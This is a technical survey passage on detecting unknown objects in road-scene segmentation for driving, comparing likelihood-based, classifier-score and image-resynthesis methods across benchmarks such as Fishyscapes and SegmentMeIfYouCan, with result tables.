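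The same study showed that flows can separate two datasets if researchers explicitly train them to do so, and that restricting the networks inside the coupling layers improves detection. The usual training objective doesn't require this separation. Many densities fit the training images equally well and differ only in where they put the remaining probability, which is why architecture matters so much. Coupling layers cannot explain the failures of PixelCNN and variational autoencoders, which don't have them, though a model that predicts pixels from nearby ones could well suffer from the same reliance on local colour.

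*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) blames the background. In the pictures of clothing and digits, the likelihood depends mostly on how many pixels are black, and digits have more of them. The proposed remedy is to train a second model p_b on perturbed training images, which keep the background statistics but lose much of the object, and to use the ratio of the two likelihoods:

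s(x) = log p_b(x) − log p(x)

Whatever both models find easy to predict cancels out. The AUROC for digits against clothing rose from 0.091, far worse than guessing, to 0.996.

The ratio helps only when the background model makes the same mistake as the main one. *Resultant* (2024) shows this by subtracting the average separation that plain likelihood achieves from that of the ratio, which leaves

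E_ood[log p_b(x)] − E_id[log p_b(x)]

The difference is positive if the background model assigns a higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images than to the familiar ones. Otherwise, the ratio makes the average separation worse. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) adds that both models have to capture the background equally well and that the second model introduces two more settings to tune. Its own method corrects the likelihood using a measure of image complexity, so it needs no second model.

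### Density of road-scene features

Blum and colleagues fitted a normalizing flow to the features of a segmentation network rather than to pixels. They argued that features have a simpler distribution than street images, and that each feature vector contains information about its surroundings. The Cityscapes training images supplied about 22 million vectors for one layer. The negative log-likelihoods of a new image's vectors, upsampled to the size of the image, form a map of OOD scores that they called embedding density. The segmentation network stays unchanged, so its mIoU remains at 80.3%, while methods that required retraining lost up to ten points.

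Such a flow can be difficult to train. Blum and colleagues could not get it to converge on one of the layers they tried, and *Learning Densities in Feature Space for Reliable Segmentation of Indoor Scenes* (2019) reports instability with some pretrained networks. The flow was also not clearly better than nearest neighbours. Blum and colleagues write that it outperformed nearest neighbours on all their datasets, but with a single layer its AP was lower on three of the four. The consistent advantage came from combining several layers.

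The scores also depended on how an image looked. On Cityscapes scenes with objects from the web pasted in, the best version had an AP of 78.9% in March 2019, but 41.9% in June, when the objects were new and blended in more realistically. Blum and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the method is sensitive to visual appearance, so visible traces of the pasting probably accounted for part of the earlier score.

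The same sensitivity is starker on real obstacles. Shoeb and colleagues compare results on LostAndFound-NoKnown, whose camera, lighting and location match Cityscapes, with those on the obstacle track of Chan and colleagues, which includes night and snow. In the table, overlap is the mean sIoU of the true obstacles, and region precision is the average share of a flagged region that lies on an obstacle.

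| Method and test set | AP | FPR95 | Overlap | Region precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding density, LostAndFound-NoKnown | 61.70% | 10.36% | 37.75% | 35.21% |
| Embedding density, obstacle track | 0.82% | 46.38% | 35.64% | 2.87% |
| Maximum softmax, LostAndFound-NoKnown | 30.14% | 33.20% | 14.20% | 62.23% |
| Maximum softmax, obstacle track | 15.72% | 16.60% | 19.72% | 15.93% |

Embedding density has twice the AP of maximum softmax on familiar-looking roads, but on the obstacle track it is barely better than random scores, which would have an AP of about 0.3%. Its overlap with the true obstacles hardly changed, while its region precision fell by a factor of twelve. The detector still covered obstacles but also flagged a lot of ordinary road. The thresholds may differ between the two test sets, which would make the last two columns less comparable. Still, we would expect this pattern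 if snow and darkness move the features of the whole scene away from the training data.

Even when the weather is the same, the result depends on how much of the scene is scored. On their own selection of LostAndFound images, Blum and colleagues measured APs of 3.0% to 4.7% for embedding density. They scored buildings and other surroundings as well as the road, whereas LostAndFound-NoKnown labels only the road and the obstacles on it. False alarms on the surroundings probably explain much of the difference from 61.70%.

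### Limits of learning from known data

Learning theory can help show whether these failures are faults of particular methods or whether no method could do better. In PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, a task is learnable if some algorithm comes as close as desired to the lowest achievable error, given enough training data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) apply this definition to a detector that is trained only on known classes but tested on unknown ones as well. They derive a condition that every learnable case must satisfy, and use it to prove that OOD detection is not learnable in several scenarios.

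For example, suppose a delivery van, which is a known class, and some unknown vehicle can have identical features. A detector makes the fewest errors by accepting those features if the unknown vehicle is rare and rejecting them if it is common. The training data contain no unknown vehicles, so they look the same in both cases, and no algorithm can make the right choice in both.

Such proofs depend on which unknowns the theory allows. Fang and colleagues note that some of their conditions may not hold in practice, for instance because real unknowns are less troublesome than the worst imaginable ones. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax the definition of learnability by letting the amount of training data needed vary from case to case (non-uniform learnability), rather than requiring one amount to suffice for every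 case (uniform learnability). Several negative results become positive under this definition, and Garov and Chaudhuri provide algorithms for the learnable cases. However, an engineer who doesn't know which unknowns the car will meet may still be unable to tell how much data is enough.

In their critique of classifier-based detection, Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the features. For four ImageNet classifiers, they trained a linear "oracle" on the features of both familiar images and the unfamiliar ones, which a real detector would not have during training. Even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups on the harder datasets. A non-linear oracle might do better, and earlier layers may keep information that the last one has lost, so their claim that the remaining error is irreducible for any feature-based method is too strong. But where the final features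 of familiar and unfamiliar images are identical, the logits are too, so none of the scores from the previous section can separate them.

Their other experiment is harder to dismiss. When they kept only the few dozen or few hundred feature directions that best detected a given OOD dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than ten points on average. For vision transformers, a newer type of network, this closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. The features contained the useful information, but irrelevant variation had obscured it in the distance. The best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance what the unknown objects will be.

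## 2016–2021: the first benchmarks with unknown objects on roads

Most early tests mixed whole images from unrelated photo collections. On a road, the unknown object usually fills only a small part of an otherwise ordinary image, so a detector also has to locate it. WildDash, a 2018 driving dataset, was an intermediate step. Hendrycks and colleagues describe its fifteen "negative images" as coming from entirely different settings, so a detector should mark the whole image as unknown.

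Unknown objects are rare on real roads, and filming them in traffic is dangerous. For later test sets, researchers therefore staged the objects, pasted them into photographs, simulated them, held a class back from training, or collected pictures from the web.

### Staged obstacles and pasted objects

For *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) placed 37 types of obstacle, including a pallet, a football and a toy car, on streets in 13 locations and filmed them with a stereo camera on a moving car. The dataset has 112 sequences, with every tenth frame labelled. Of the 2,104 labelled frames, 1,068 form the test set. The labels cover only the obstacles and the free road ahead. Pinggera and colleagues considered objects lower than 5 cm harmless and excluded them from their results.

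Lost and Found tested hazard detection rather than novelty detection, since 26 of the 35 obstacle types in its test set also appear in the training set. The detector that Pinggera and colleagues proposed had no list of classes. It compared the left and right camera images patch by patch and tested whether each patch fitted a flat surface or an upright one. At about three false alarms per frame, it covered roughly 40% of the average obstacle.

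Blum and colleagues turned these recordings into a test of novelty detection for networks trained on Cityscapes, which was recorded with the same camera setup. For Fishyscapes Lost & Found, they removed the sequences in which the hazard is a child or a bicycle, since Cityscapes contains both. They also labelled the surroundings and assigned anything that was neither a chosen anomaly nor a Cityscapes class to the void class, which the benchmark doesn't score. The benchmark has 100 public validation images and 275 hidden test images.

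The other main part, Fishyscapes Static, has 30 public and 1,000 hidden images. Blum and colleagues made them by pasting objects from Pascal VOC, a general photo collection, onto Cityscapes scenes. The objects came from twelve classes, including cows, sofas and aeroplanes. Their size and position were random, except that mammals were more likely to appear in the lower half of the image and birds and aeroplanes in the upper half. Blum and colleagues also added synthetic fog to some backgrounds so that nobody could cheat by comparing a test image with the Cityscapes original.

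The benchmark kept its unknown objects secret because a detector developed with access to them could score well by learning to separate the training data from those particular objects rather than from anything else. Participants therefore submitted programs instead of results. Blum and colleagues also planned to run the programs every three months on new images of objects from the web, which did not exist when the participants wrote their programs.

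Maximum softmax probability had an AP of 12.9% on the pasted objects and 1.8% on the real ones. The real obstacles are much smaller, which lowers AP even for random scores, from 2.5% to 0.3%. FPR95, which doesn't depend on how common the unknown pixels are, rose only from 39.8% to 44.8%. Softmax entropy was slightly better on AP and no better on FPR95.

Monte Carlo dropout did much better on the pasted objects. Blum and colleagues scored each pixel by the mutual information between the prediction and the network's weights:

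I(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, as before. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual runs leaves only the disagreement between them. At the edge of a pavement, every run may split its probability evenly between "road" and "pavement", which gives high entropy but no disagreement. AP was 48.7% on the pasted objects and 9.8% on the real ones. This time FPR95 rose as well, from 15.5% to 38.5%, so small objects alone cannot explain the gap. Adding dropout also meant retraining the network, and its mIoU fell from 80.3% to 73.8%.

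### Simulated objects and held-out classes

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that pasted objects are too easy to spot. The light on them often comes from a different direction than the light on the street, and software for detecting doctored photographs can already pick up such traces. For StreetHazards, they instead placed 3D models in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and rendered each scene with the object in it. The training set has 5,125 images from three simulated towns. The test set has 1,500 images from two other towns and includes 250 different models.

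The artificial look isn't new to the network, because the training images come from the same simulator. However, Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the objects' sizes and locations may be unrealistic, and the objects include whales, pirate ships and a lunar module. They also include motorcycles, trailers and fire trucks, although "vehicle" is one of the twelve known classes. StreetHazards therefore mixes near-distribution shifts with objects that drivers would not encounter.

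BDD-Anomaly, the companion set, uses real images from BDD100K, a collection of American driving scenes. Hendrycks and colleagues chose motorcycles, bicycles and trains as the unknown classes and moved every image containing one of them to the test set. This left 6,280 images for training, 910 for validation and 810 for testing. The objects appear in natural positions and lighting, but they cover only three classes, which are unevenly represented. BDD100K has 10,229 bicycles, 4,296 motorcycles and 180 trains.

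A network trained on Cityscapes has already learned all three classes, so anyone using BDD-Anomaly has to train a new one. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) describes a variant of the dataset in which bicycles are a known class, so scores on it are not comparable with those on the original.

The maximum logit had the highest AP of the six scores that Hendrycks and colleagues compared. It reached 10.6% on StreetHazards and 5.4% on BDD-Anomaly, while maximum softmax reached 6.6% and 3.7%. Both scores wrongly marked borders between known regions as anomalous, though the maximum logit did so less. This may be because one class's logit can rise as the other's falls, so the larger logit stays high across the border while the softmax probability is split between the two classes.

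StreetHazards also has a "background" class for everything outside the other known classes. The predicted probability of this class worked badly as an OOD score, with an AUROC of 58.6%. Presumably the network had learned to recognize the particular things labeled as background in the training towns, rather than unfamiliar objects in general.

These figures are not directly comparable with those from Fishyscapes. To save memory, Hendrycks and colleagues computed each metric for each image and then averaged the results. This method does not penalise a detector for giving high scores to all pixels in night scenes, as long as the unknown object still ranks highest within its own image. Shoeb and colleagues pool the pixels of the whole test set, which penalises such a detector. Pooling is closer to how a detector works in a car that uses one threshold day and night.

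### Photographs from the web

Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019) created RoadAnomaly to test a new kind of detector, which they presented in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*. They found little suitable test data, so they collected 60 web photographs of animals, rocks, lost tyres, construction equipment and other unexpected things on or near roads, and outlined the objects by hand.

They also scored the same Lost and Found images twice, once over the whole picture and once over the road only. All scores were higher on the road, where a detector cannot raise false alarms about buildings or trees. Some alarms outside the road were correct but counted as errors. In one picture, the detector flagged a garbage bin, and this counted against it because nobody had labelled the bin as an obstacle.

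Chan and colleagues built SegmentMeIfYouCan in 2021 partly from this collection. Its anomaly set, RoadAnomaly21, has 100 test images, 68 of them new, with 26 types of object. Anything that clearly fits a Cityscapes class counts as known, and other objects, such as animals or unfamiliar vehicles, count as anomalies wherever they appear. Street lights and background mountains or water also fit no Cityscapes class, but they go into the void class because a driver would hardly consider them anomalous.

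The obstacle set, RoadObstacle21, has 327 test images with 31 types of object, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. The images show several road surfaces, and some were taken at night or in snow. Chan and colleagues evaluate detection only within the road area. Their definition of an obstacle includes familiar objects, but all the obstacles in this set are also anomalies. They released the test images for both sets but not the labels.

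| Test set | Source of the objects | Test images | What counts as unknown | Area scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | staged | 1,068 | any obstacle, familiar or not | road |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | staged | 275 | obstacles outside the Cityscapes classes | whole image except void |
| Fishyscapes Static | pasted | 1,000 | twelve Pascal VOC classes | whole image except void |
| StreetHazards | simulated | 1,500 | 250 inserted models | whole image |
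| BDD-Anomaly | held-out classes | 810 | motorcycles, bicycles, trains | whole image except void |
| RoadAnomaly | web | 60 | unexpected objects on or near the road | whole image |
| RoadAnomaly21 | web | 100 | objects outside the Cityscapes classes | whole image except void |
| RoadObstacle21 | staged | 327 | any object on the road | road |

Other papers often give different counts. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021) and Chan and colleagues both list 1,203 test images for Lost and Found, perhaps because the released files contain more labelled frames than the original paper describes. *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) gives the same number for the much smaller Fishyscapes version.

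*OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses 412 images for RoadObstacle21. This equals the 327 regular images plus 85 taken at night and in extreme weather, which Chan and colleagues offered separately and left out of their own experiments. Chan and colleagues also count nine types of object in Lost and Found rather than 37, and seven after removing children and bicycles, probably because they use broader categories.

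### How the classifier scores fared

Chan and colleagues ran the same evaluation on four of these sets. They replaced the original Lost and Found with their filtered version, LostAndFound-NoKnown, and used the validation images of Fishyscapes. The table gives the AP of each method, and its last row gives the approximate AP of random scores, calculated from the published pixel shares.

| Method | RoadAnomaly21 | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound-NoKnown |
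|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 28.0% | 5.6% | 15.7% | 30.1% |
| ODIN | 33.1% | 15.5% | 21.2% | 51.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 20.0% | 32.9% | 20.9% | 55.0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 28.9% | 14.4% | 3.7% | 36.2% |
| Ensemble | 17.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| Random | 14% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

None of the five methods is best on every dataset. The Mahalanobis distance is the best on the two sets that share a camera with Cityscapes, but worse than maximum softmax on the web photographs. Like embedding density, it performs worse when the scene looks different from the training data. The ensemble performs close to random on Fishyscapes Lost & Found.

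Maximum softmax also does much better when only the road is scored, with an AP of 30.1% on LostAndFound-NoKnown against 5.6% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. The scored area explains only part of the difference, because the two selections contain different images and unknown pixels are nearly three times as common in LostAndFound-NoKnown.

The classifier scores look worse when obstacles are counted instead of pixels. On RoadObstacle21, maximum softmax found 133 of the 388 obstacles at the most lenient overlap threshold, τ = 0.25, and raised 1,494 false alarms, or between four and five per image. The ensemble found 53 obstacles and raised 3,758 false alarms.

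By 2025, the best methods on this set scored far higher than the older ones. Shoeb and colleagues list an AP of 95.12% for RbA, a mask-based method that also trains on stand-in unknown objects, against 15.72% for maximum softmax and less than 5% for dropout and ensembles. The gap partly reflects a change of network, since Chan and colleagues let participants choose their own segmentation models and the older entries use older ones, so it doesn't show that classifier scores are useless on roads.

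Shoeb and colleagues tested this by computing simple scores on a network built around DINOv2, a vision model trained on a large image collection without labels. On RoadObstacle21, the maximum logit and softmax entropy both had an AP of 42.73% and an FPR95 of about 4.3%. These figures agree so closely that one of them may be an error. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, the maximum logit had an AP of 60.19% and entropy 36.87%. The experiment didn't include maximum softmax, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the network exactly. Still, a better network seems to have greatly improved the results of the old formulas, though not enough to close the gap.

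### Objections to the design

Shoeb and colleagues first object to scoring only the road. The benchmark supplies the road's outline from human labels, whereas a car would have to get it from another network. Given a correct outline, the task is only to separate objects from road surface, which is easier than recognising something unknown in a full scene, and some methods are designed to exploit this. Scoring only the road is a reasonable way to focus on hazards, but the score then leaves out every error in finding the road, including when the road-finding network cuts an obstacle out of the road area and the detector never considers it.

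Before counting obstacles, the default procedure deletes every flagged region under 50 pixels, or under 500 on the anomaly set. Shoeb and colleagues object that this discards detections of small debris and hides scattered false alarms. The second problem seems more serious. Chan and colleagues based the limits on the smallest labelled objects, so a complete detection should survive, though a partial detection of a small obstacle can be deleted. But a detector can produce many tiny false alarms across the road without any penalty in the obstacle counts. The deletion doesn't affect AP or FPR95, and participants may submit their own masks instead of using the default.

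The default threshold, which is chosen using the test labels, is harder to defend. Shoeb and colleagues point out that it conceals how sensitive some detectors are. If one detector gives obstacles a score of 0.51 and road 0.50, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1, both have perfect AP, and the benchmark finds a perfect threshold for each. In a car, where engineers set the threshold beforehand, a slight change in the light could make the first detector fail without affecting the second. Shoeb and colleagues want metrics that measure the margin between obstacle and road scores.

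Another weakness is the small number of object types, 31 in RoadObstacle21 and seven in LostAndFound-NoKnown. The number of images overstates the variety. Chan and colleagues count 12 scenes in the 1,043 images of LostAndFound-NoKnown and eight in the 327 images of RoadObstacle21. Many images show the same object at different distances, so a detector that misses one unusual object may miss it dozens of times. RoadAnomaly21 avoids this repetition by showing a new scene in every image, but it has only 100 images. Chan and colleagues warn that their data come nowhere near covering every possible anomaly and that a good result should not be taken as a safety guarantee.

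Shoeb and colleagues left two of the other sets out of their survey. Fishyscapes Static pastes objects into street scenes. Many detectors are trained with pasted objects as stand-in unknowns, so they may do well on this set because they recognise pasting. Many of RoadAnomaly's images come from cameras at heights and angles that a car's camera would never have, so a detector may fail on them for reasons that have little to do with the object.

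Shoeb and colleagues consider the existing benchmarks saturated, which is fair for pixel scores on RoadObstacle21, where the best AP is above 95%. Their tables show lower scores for whole obstacles. RbA has a component F1 of only 57.44%, and the best F1 of any method is 78.4%. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, the best AP is 85.07% and the best F1 is 72.6%. Methods can still improve on the old images, but better scores there may be weak evidence of progress on occluded or moving objects, which Shoeb and colleagues find missing from current data. They ask for new recordings with video and several sensors.

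### Single objects, video and weather

Some later sets address these gaps. Nekrasov and colleagues relabelled RoadAnomaly21, RoadObstacle21 and Fishyscapes Lost & Found so that every unknown object has its own outline and box. A pixel detector can pass the older tests even if it marks a herd of cows as one large blob, but route planning depends on how many animals there are and which of them are moving.

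The combined benchmark, OoDIS, has 787 test images. Its AP is calculated over objects, unlike the pixel metric. A predicted object counts as correct if its overlap with the true one reaches a set threshold. Nekrasov and colleagues compute the area under the precision-recall curve at ten thresholds from 50% to 95% and average the results. Objects as small as 10 pixels count, and all objects have equal weight.

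The first results were poor. The best of three methods, which combined a mask-based detector with a general-purpose segmentation model, had an average AP of 25.19%, or 42.81% at the most lenient limit. It scored 11.42% on the web photographs, where an image often contains several unknown objects. The weakest method, which used neither outside training data nor an extra model, scored 0.19%.

Nekrasov and colleagues list three video datasets from 2022 that test whether a method can follow an unknown object from frame to frame. Street Obstacle Sequences has 1,129 labelled images in 20 sequences, and Wuppertal Obstacle Sequences has 938 in 44; both use staged objects. Carla Wildlife has 1,210 images in 26 simulated sequences. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduces ComsAmy, a dataset with varied weather, complicated traffic scenes and a broad range of anomalies.

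Scores on the older sets have kept rising. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports APs of 95.26% on Fishyscapes Static and 93.12% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, where maximum softmax originally scored 12.9% and 1.8%. These scores may not be comparable, because Fishyscapes has both hidden test images and small public validation sets, and papers may report either. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning* used the public images to choose which version of its trained network to keep, a common step that inflates validation scores.

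A method's rank on a leaderboard also depends on the metric. When *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* appeared in 2024, its method ranked first on SegmentMeIfYouCan for FPR95, region precision and component F1, but fourth for AP and sixth for overlap with the true objects.

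## 2019–2024: rebuilding the image and comparing it with the original

The detector that Lis and colleagues tested on RoadAnomaly turns the segmentation network's predicted labels back into an image of the street and searches for places where this image differs from the camera image. The method, which they called image resynthesis, does not use the network's confidence.

Earlier detectors of this kind compressed and reconstructed the image with an autoencoder, in the hope that it would reconstruct unfamiliar objects poorly. Lis and colleagues found that autoencoders tend to produce a lower-quality copy of everything, including unknown objects. On the Lost and Found dataset, an autoencoder trained on small patches of empty road detected only the edges of the obstacles. A label map discards much more of the image than an autoencoder does, and it has no label for an unfamiliar object such as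 a sofa.

### One object in three steps

Suppose a sofa lies in the lane and the segmentation network labels it "road".

1. The segmentation network S turns the camera image x into a label map, ŷ = S(x). The sofa's pixels now have the same label as the asphalt around them.
2. A generator G, trained on Cityscapes label maps and the matching photographs, produces a new image from the labels alone, x̂ = G(ŷ). Where the sofa was, x̂ shows asphalt.
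3. A comparison network C receives both images and the label map and outputs an OOD score for every pixel, s = C(x, x̂, ŷ). The score should be high on the sofa.

In the third step, a comparison network compares features that a pretrained image classifier extracts from both images at several scales. Subtracting one image from the other would not work, because almost every pixel changes a little. The label "car" does not specify a colour, so a red car may come back white, and the road may come back in a different grey. The network has to ignore such changes and react where the rebuilt image shows asphalt and the original shows upholstery.

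Lis and colleagues trained the comparison network without any unknown objects by imitating the mistakes that such objects cause. They took correct label maps from Cityscapes, changed the labels of some randomly chosen objects to other known classes, and generated images from the altered maps. Where the original image showed a car, the generated one might show something shaped like a car but textured like a building. The network learned to mark the pixels of the relabelled objects.

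Since only foreground objects were relabelled in this way, the comparison network might have learned to flag every foreground object. Lis and colleagues checked this with images of pedestrians. The comparison network flagged people whom a weaker segmentation network had mislabelled, but not people whom a better one had labelled correctly. In the terms of the first section, the method is closer to an error detector than to a novelty detector, though it also flagged a fence and a dark sky that merely looked unlike the training images.

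The method can miss an object when the wrong label describes it fairly well. In two of the published failures, the segmentation network labelled animals as "person" and a load of hay as "vegetation", and the comparison network detected little discrepancy. Lis and colleagues reply that the car's label map still contains an obstacle. This works for the animals, since a car should brake for a person too, but the hay may remain a hazard if the planner is designed to treat vegetation as something that stays at the roadside.

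False alarms were the larger problem. In *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021), Di Biase, Blum and colleagues rebuilt the method with a stronger segmentation network and generator, which raised its AUROC on Lost and Found from 0.82 to 0.93. On the hidden images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, however, its AP was only 5.7% and its FPR95 was 48%. In *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020), Lis, Honari and colleagues report an AP of 67.0% and an FPR95 of 6.0% for resynthesis on the same 275 images when only the road is scored. The two implementations may differ, but the gap suggests that most false alarms were on buildings, trees and other surroundings, where the generator has to fill in far more detail than on asphalt.

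### SynBoost: adding uncertainty

Di Biase and colleagues describe three possible outcomes for an unknown object: it blends into the background, as when the whole sofa is labelled "road"; it gets a single wrong label; or it breaks up into a patchwork of labels, as with a dog labelled part person, part vegetation and part terrain. In the first two cases, the network is often confident, so softmax entropy misses the object, but resynthesis can find it. With a patchwork, the generator produces a muddled image that is hard to compare with the original, but the entropy is high.

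Their method, SynBoost, therefore gives the comparison network three additional maps. One is the softmax entropy. Another is based on the two largest class probabilities, p₁ and p₂, and approaches 1 when they are nearly tied:

d = 1 − p₁ + p₂

The third is the perceptual difference between the two images,

V(x, x̂) = Σᵢ (1/Mᵢ) · ‖Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(x̂)‖₁

where Fᵢ is the output of layer i of a pretrained classifier and Mᵢ is the number of values in it. The final OOD score is a weighted average of the comparison network's output and the three maps.

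Besides relabelled objects, Di Biase and colleagues also used the void class of Cityscapes as training examples of anomalies, together with the labels that the segmentation network predicted there. On the public images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, this change raised the average AP from 15% to 39%, and the uncertainty maps raised it further to 58%. The final averaging lowered AP to 55% but cut FPR95 from 66% to 40%. The largest gain in AP came from training the comparison network on real things that have no class, which gives up part of the original method's appeal. On the hidden images, SynBoost reached an AP of 43.2%, and the segmentation network kept its mIoU of 83.5%.

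Speed is a weakness of the whole approach, because the generator cannot start until the labels are ready and the comparison cannot start until the generator has finished. Di Biase and colleagues measured SynBoost on an NVIDIA 1080 Ti, a desktop graphics card:

| Step | Full version | Light version |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 1,256 ms | 47 ms |
| Image generation | 192 ms | 62 ms |
| Perceptual difference | 13 ms | 13 ms |
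| Comparison network | 53 ms | 53 ms |
| Total | 1,514 ms | 175 ms |

At 50 km/h, a car travels 21 metres while the full version runs and 2.4 metres while the light version runs. Most of the full version's time goes into segmentation, which the car needs anyway. In the light version, the added steps take nearly three quarters of the time, and its AP on the public images is 36.0%, compared with 55.1% for the full version. Newer hardware would shorten all these times, but in 2025 Shoeb and colleagues still named high inference time as a key disadvantage of these methods.

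*From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025) describes a related method, SynthCP, that combines confidence and comparison differently. Where the top softmax probability p exceeds a threshold, SynthCP discards the comparison and uses 1 − p as the score. This suppresses false alarms on objects that the network recognises easily. But it also gives a low score to any unknown object that the network labels with high confidence, which is the case that resynthesis should catch.

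### Erasing the road patch by patch

Lis and colleagues had earlier generated the street image from labels. In their 2020 method, they instead erased patches of road and used an inpainting network to fill the gaps based on the surrounding pixels. They used a network already trained on general scene photographs, without training it further. If a patch completely covers a sofa on the road, the surrounding pixels show only road, so the network fills the gap with road.

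The method moves a window of 400 by 400 pixels across the image and refills the road within the central 200 by 200. If this central patch covers only part of an object, such as a sofa, the inpainting network may continue the visible part and recreate the object. Neighbouring patches therefore overlap by 70%, and the method averages the fillings of each pixel, giving more weight to patches centred near it. An object too large for any patch could still appear in the rebuilt image.

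To train the comparison network, Lis and colleagues pasted small cut-outs of people, vehicles, signs and traffic lights from Cityscapes onto the road. They tested variants of the method on newly recorded frames, 105 in daylight and 55 in snowfall. The table gives the AP on the road area.

| Variant | Daylight | Snowfall |
|---|---|---|
| Inpainting, comparison network | 84.7% | 55.3% |
| Resynthesis from labels, comparison network | 69.9% | 53.9% |
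| No rebuilt image, comparison network | 81.9% | 31.7% |
| Inpainting, plain pixel difference | 15.3% | 28.8% |

The last row confirms that pixel differences are a poor score even when the rebuilt road takes its colour from the real one. The third row is more surprising because the comparison network received two copies of the original image, so it had nothing to compare, yet it lost less than three points in daylight. It had apparently learned to recognise objects on a road directly. Resynthesis from labels did worse than using no rebuilt image, because the generator gave every road the texture of its training roads and so created differences on unfamiliar surfaces.

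The inpainted image made a large difference in snowfall, though all the snow frames come from one sequence. Lis and colleagues added noise to the training images so that rough asphalt would cause fewer false alarms. Leaving the noise out raised AP in snowfall to 65.7% but lowered it in daylight to 77.7%.

Erasing road patches requires an outline of the road. The method's FPR95 on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found test images was 1.0% with the labelled outline, but 99.1% with one from a segmentation network, because the network's outline excluded some obstacles. Lis and colleagues argue that the car would not drive outside the outline anyway, which is true if the planner treats everything there as blocked.

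### JSRNet and DaCUP: learning the look of the road

*Road Anomaly Detection by Partial Image Reconstruction with Segmentation Coupling* (Vojir, Sipka and colleagues, 2021) introduced JSRNet, which also reconstructs only the road but doesn't use a general image generator. JSRNet adds a small module to an existing segmentation network. The module compresses the network's features through a narrow bottleneck and reconstructs the road surface from them, so anything that isn't road should be reconstructed poorly.

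JSRNet measures the error with structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and local structure rather than single pixels. Training pushes the similarity up on the road and down on anomalies. A second module combines the reconstruction error with the segmentation logits and learns to separate road from anomaly, and the total loss is

L = L_class + 0.5 · L_rec

where L_class is the cross-entropy of that decision and L_rec is the reconstruction loss. Zhao and colleagues note that JSRNet still raises false alarms on thin structures and is sensitive to poor image quality.

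A narrow bottleneck may be unable to represent asphalt, cobbles and wet concrete at once. *Image-Consistent Detection of Road Anomalies as Unpredictable Patches* (Vojíř and Matas, 2023) introduced DaCUP, which has a bottleneck designed to represent several distinct road appearances. DaCUP also uses the current image as a reference. One part compares each patch's features with those of known surfaces in the same frame, much like a nearest-neighbour search. Another inpaints suspicious regions and dismisses those that the surroundings predict well. An unfamiliar surface can therefore be classed as normal if the rest of the road looks the same.

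### DOoD: diffusion without rebuilding

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. Most detectors based on one add noise to an image, let the model clean it step by step, and use the difference from the original as the score. Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond*, considered street images too large for this and applied diffusion to the features of a segmentation network instead. Their method, DOoD, adds Gaussian noise ε to a feature vector x₀,

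xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ᾱₜ falls as the noise level t rises. The model then predicts the noise as ε̂, and the score is the negative cosine of the angle between the prediction and the truth:

sₜ = − (ε̂ · ε) / (‖ε̂‖ ‖ε‖)

The two vectors should point in similar directions for familiar features, which gives a low score. DOoD takes a weighted sum over 25 noise levels and averages the result with an energy score from the logits. It never completes a reconstruction, so it can process all the noise levels in parallel.

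Galesso and colleagues compared this directional score with the usual reconstruction error on RoadAnomaly. The reconstruction error had an AP of 52.5% at the lowest noise level and 84.6% at its best level, which they could identify only with the test labels. The directional score had its best AP, 86.7%, at the lowest noise level.

DOoD processes each feature vector separately because a diffusion model with access to neighbouring features can use them to clean up an unknown object as well. Lis and colleagues needed overlapping patches for the same reason. A model with access to neighbouring features had an AP of 67.3% on RoadAnomaly, compared with 84.7% for the version without it.

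### Familiar and unfamiliar roads

Shoeb and colleagues list results for these methods on the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track and on LostAndFound-NoKnown, but they give no LostAndFound-NoKnown results for SynBoost.

| Method | Obstacle track AP | Obstacle track FPR95 | LostAndFound-NoKnown AP | LostAndFound-NoKnown FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image resynthesis | 37.71% | 4.70% | 57.08% | 8.82% |
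| SynBoost | 71.34% | 3.15% | – | – |
| JSRNet | 28.09% | 28.86% | 74.17% | 6.59% |
| DaCUP | 81.50% | 1.13% | 81.37% | 7.36% |
| DOoD | 64.30% | 2.60% | 79.50% | 3.70% |

JSRNet beats resynthesis by 17 points on roads that resemble Cityscapes but loses to it on the more varied obstacle track. Unknown pixels are rarer on the obstacle track, which lowers AP but cannot explain why JSRNet's FPR95 more than quadruples. JSRNet seems to have learned what Cityscapes roads look like rather than what roads look like in general. DaCUP has no such gap, as we would expect if comparing the road with itself helps, but the scores don't show which of its components is responsible.

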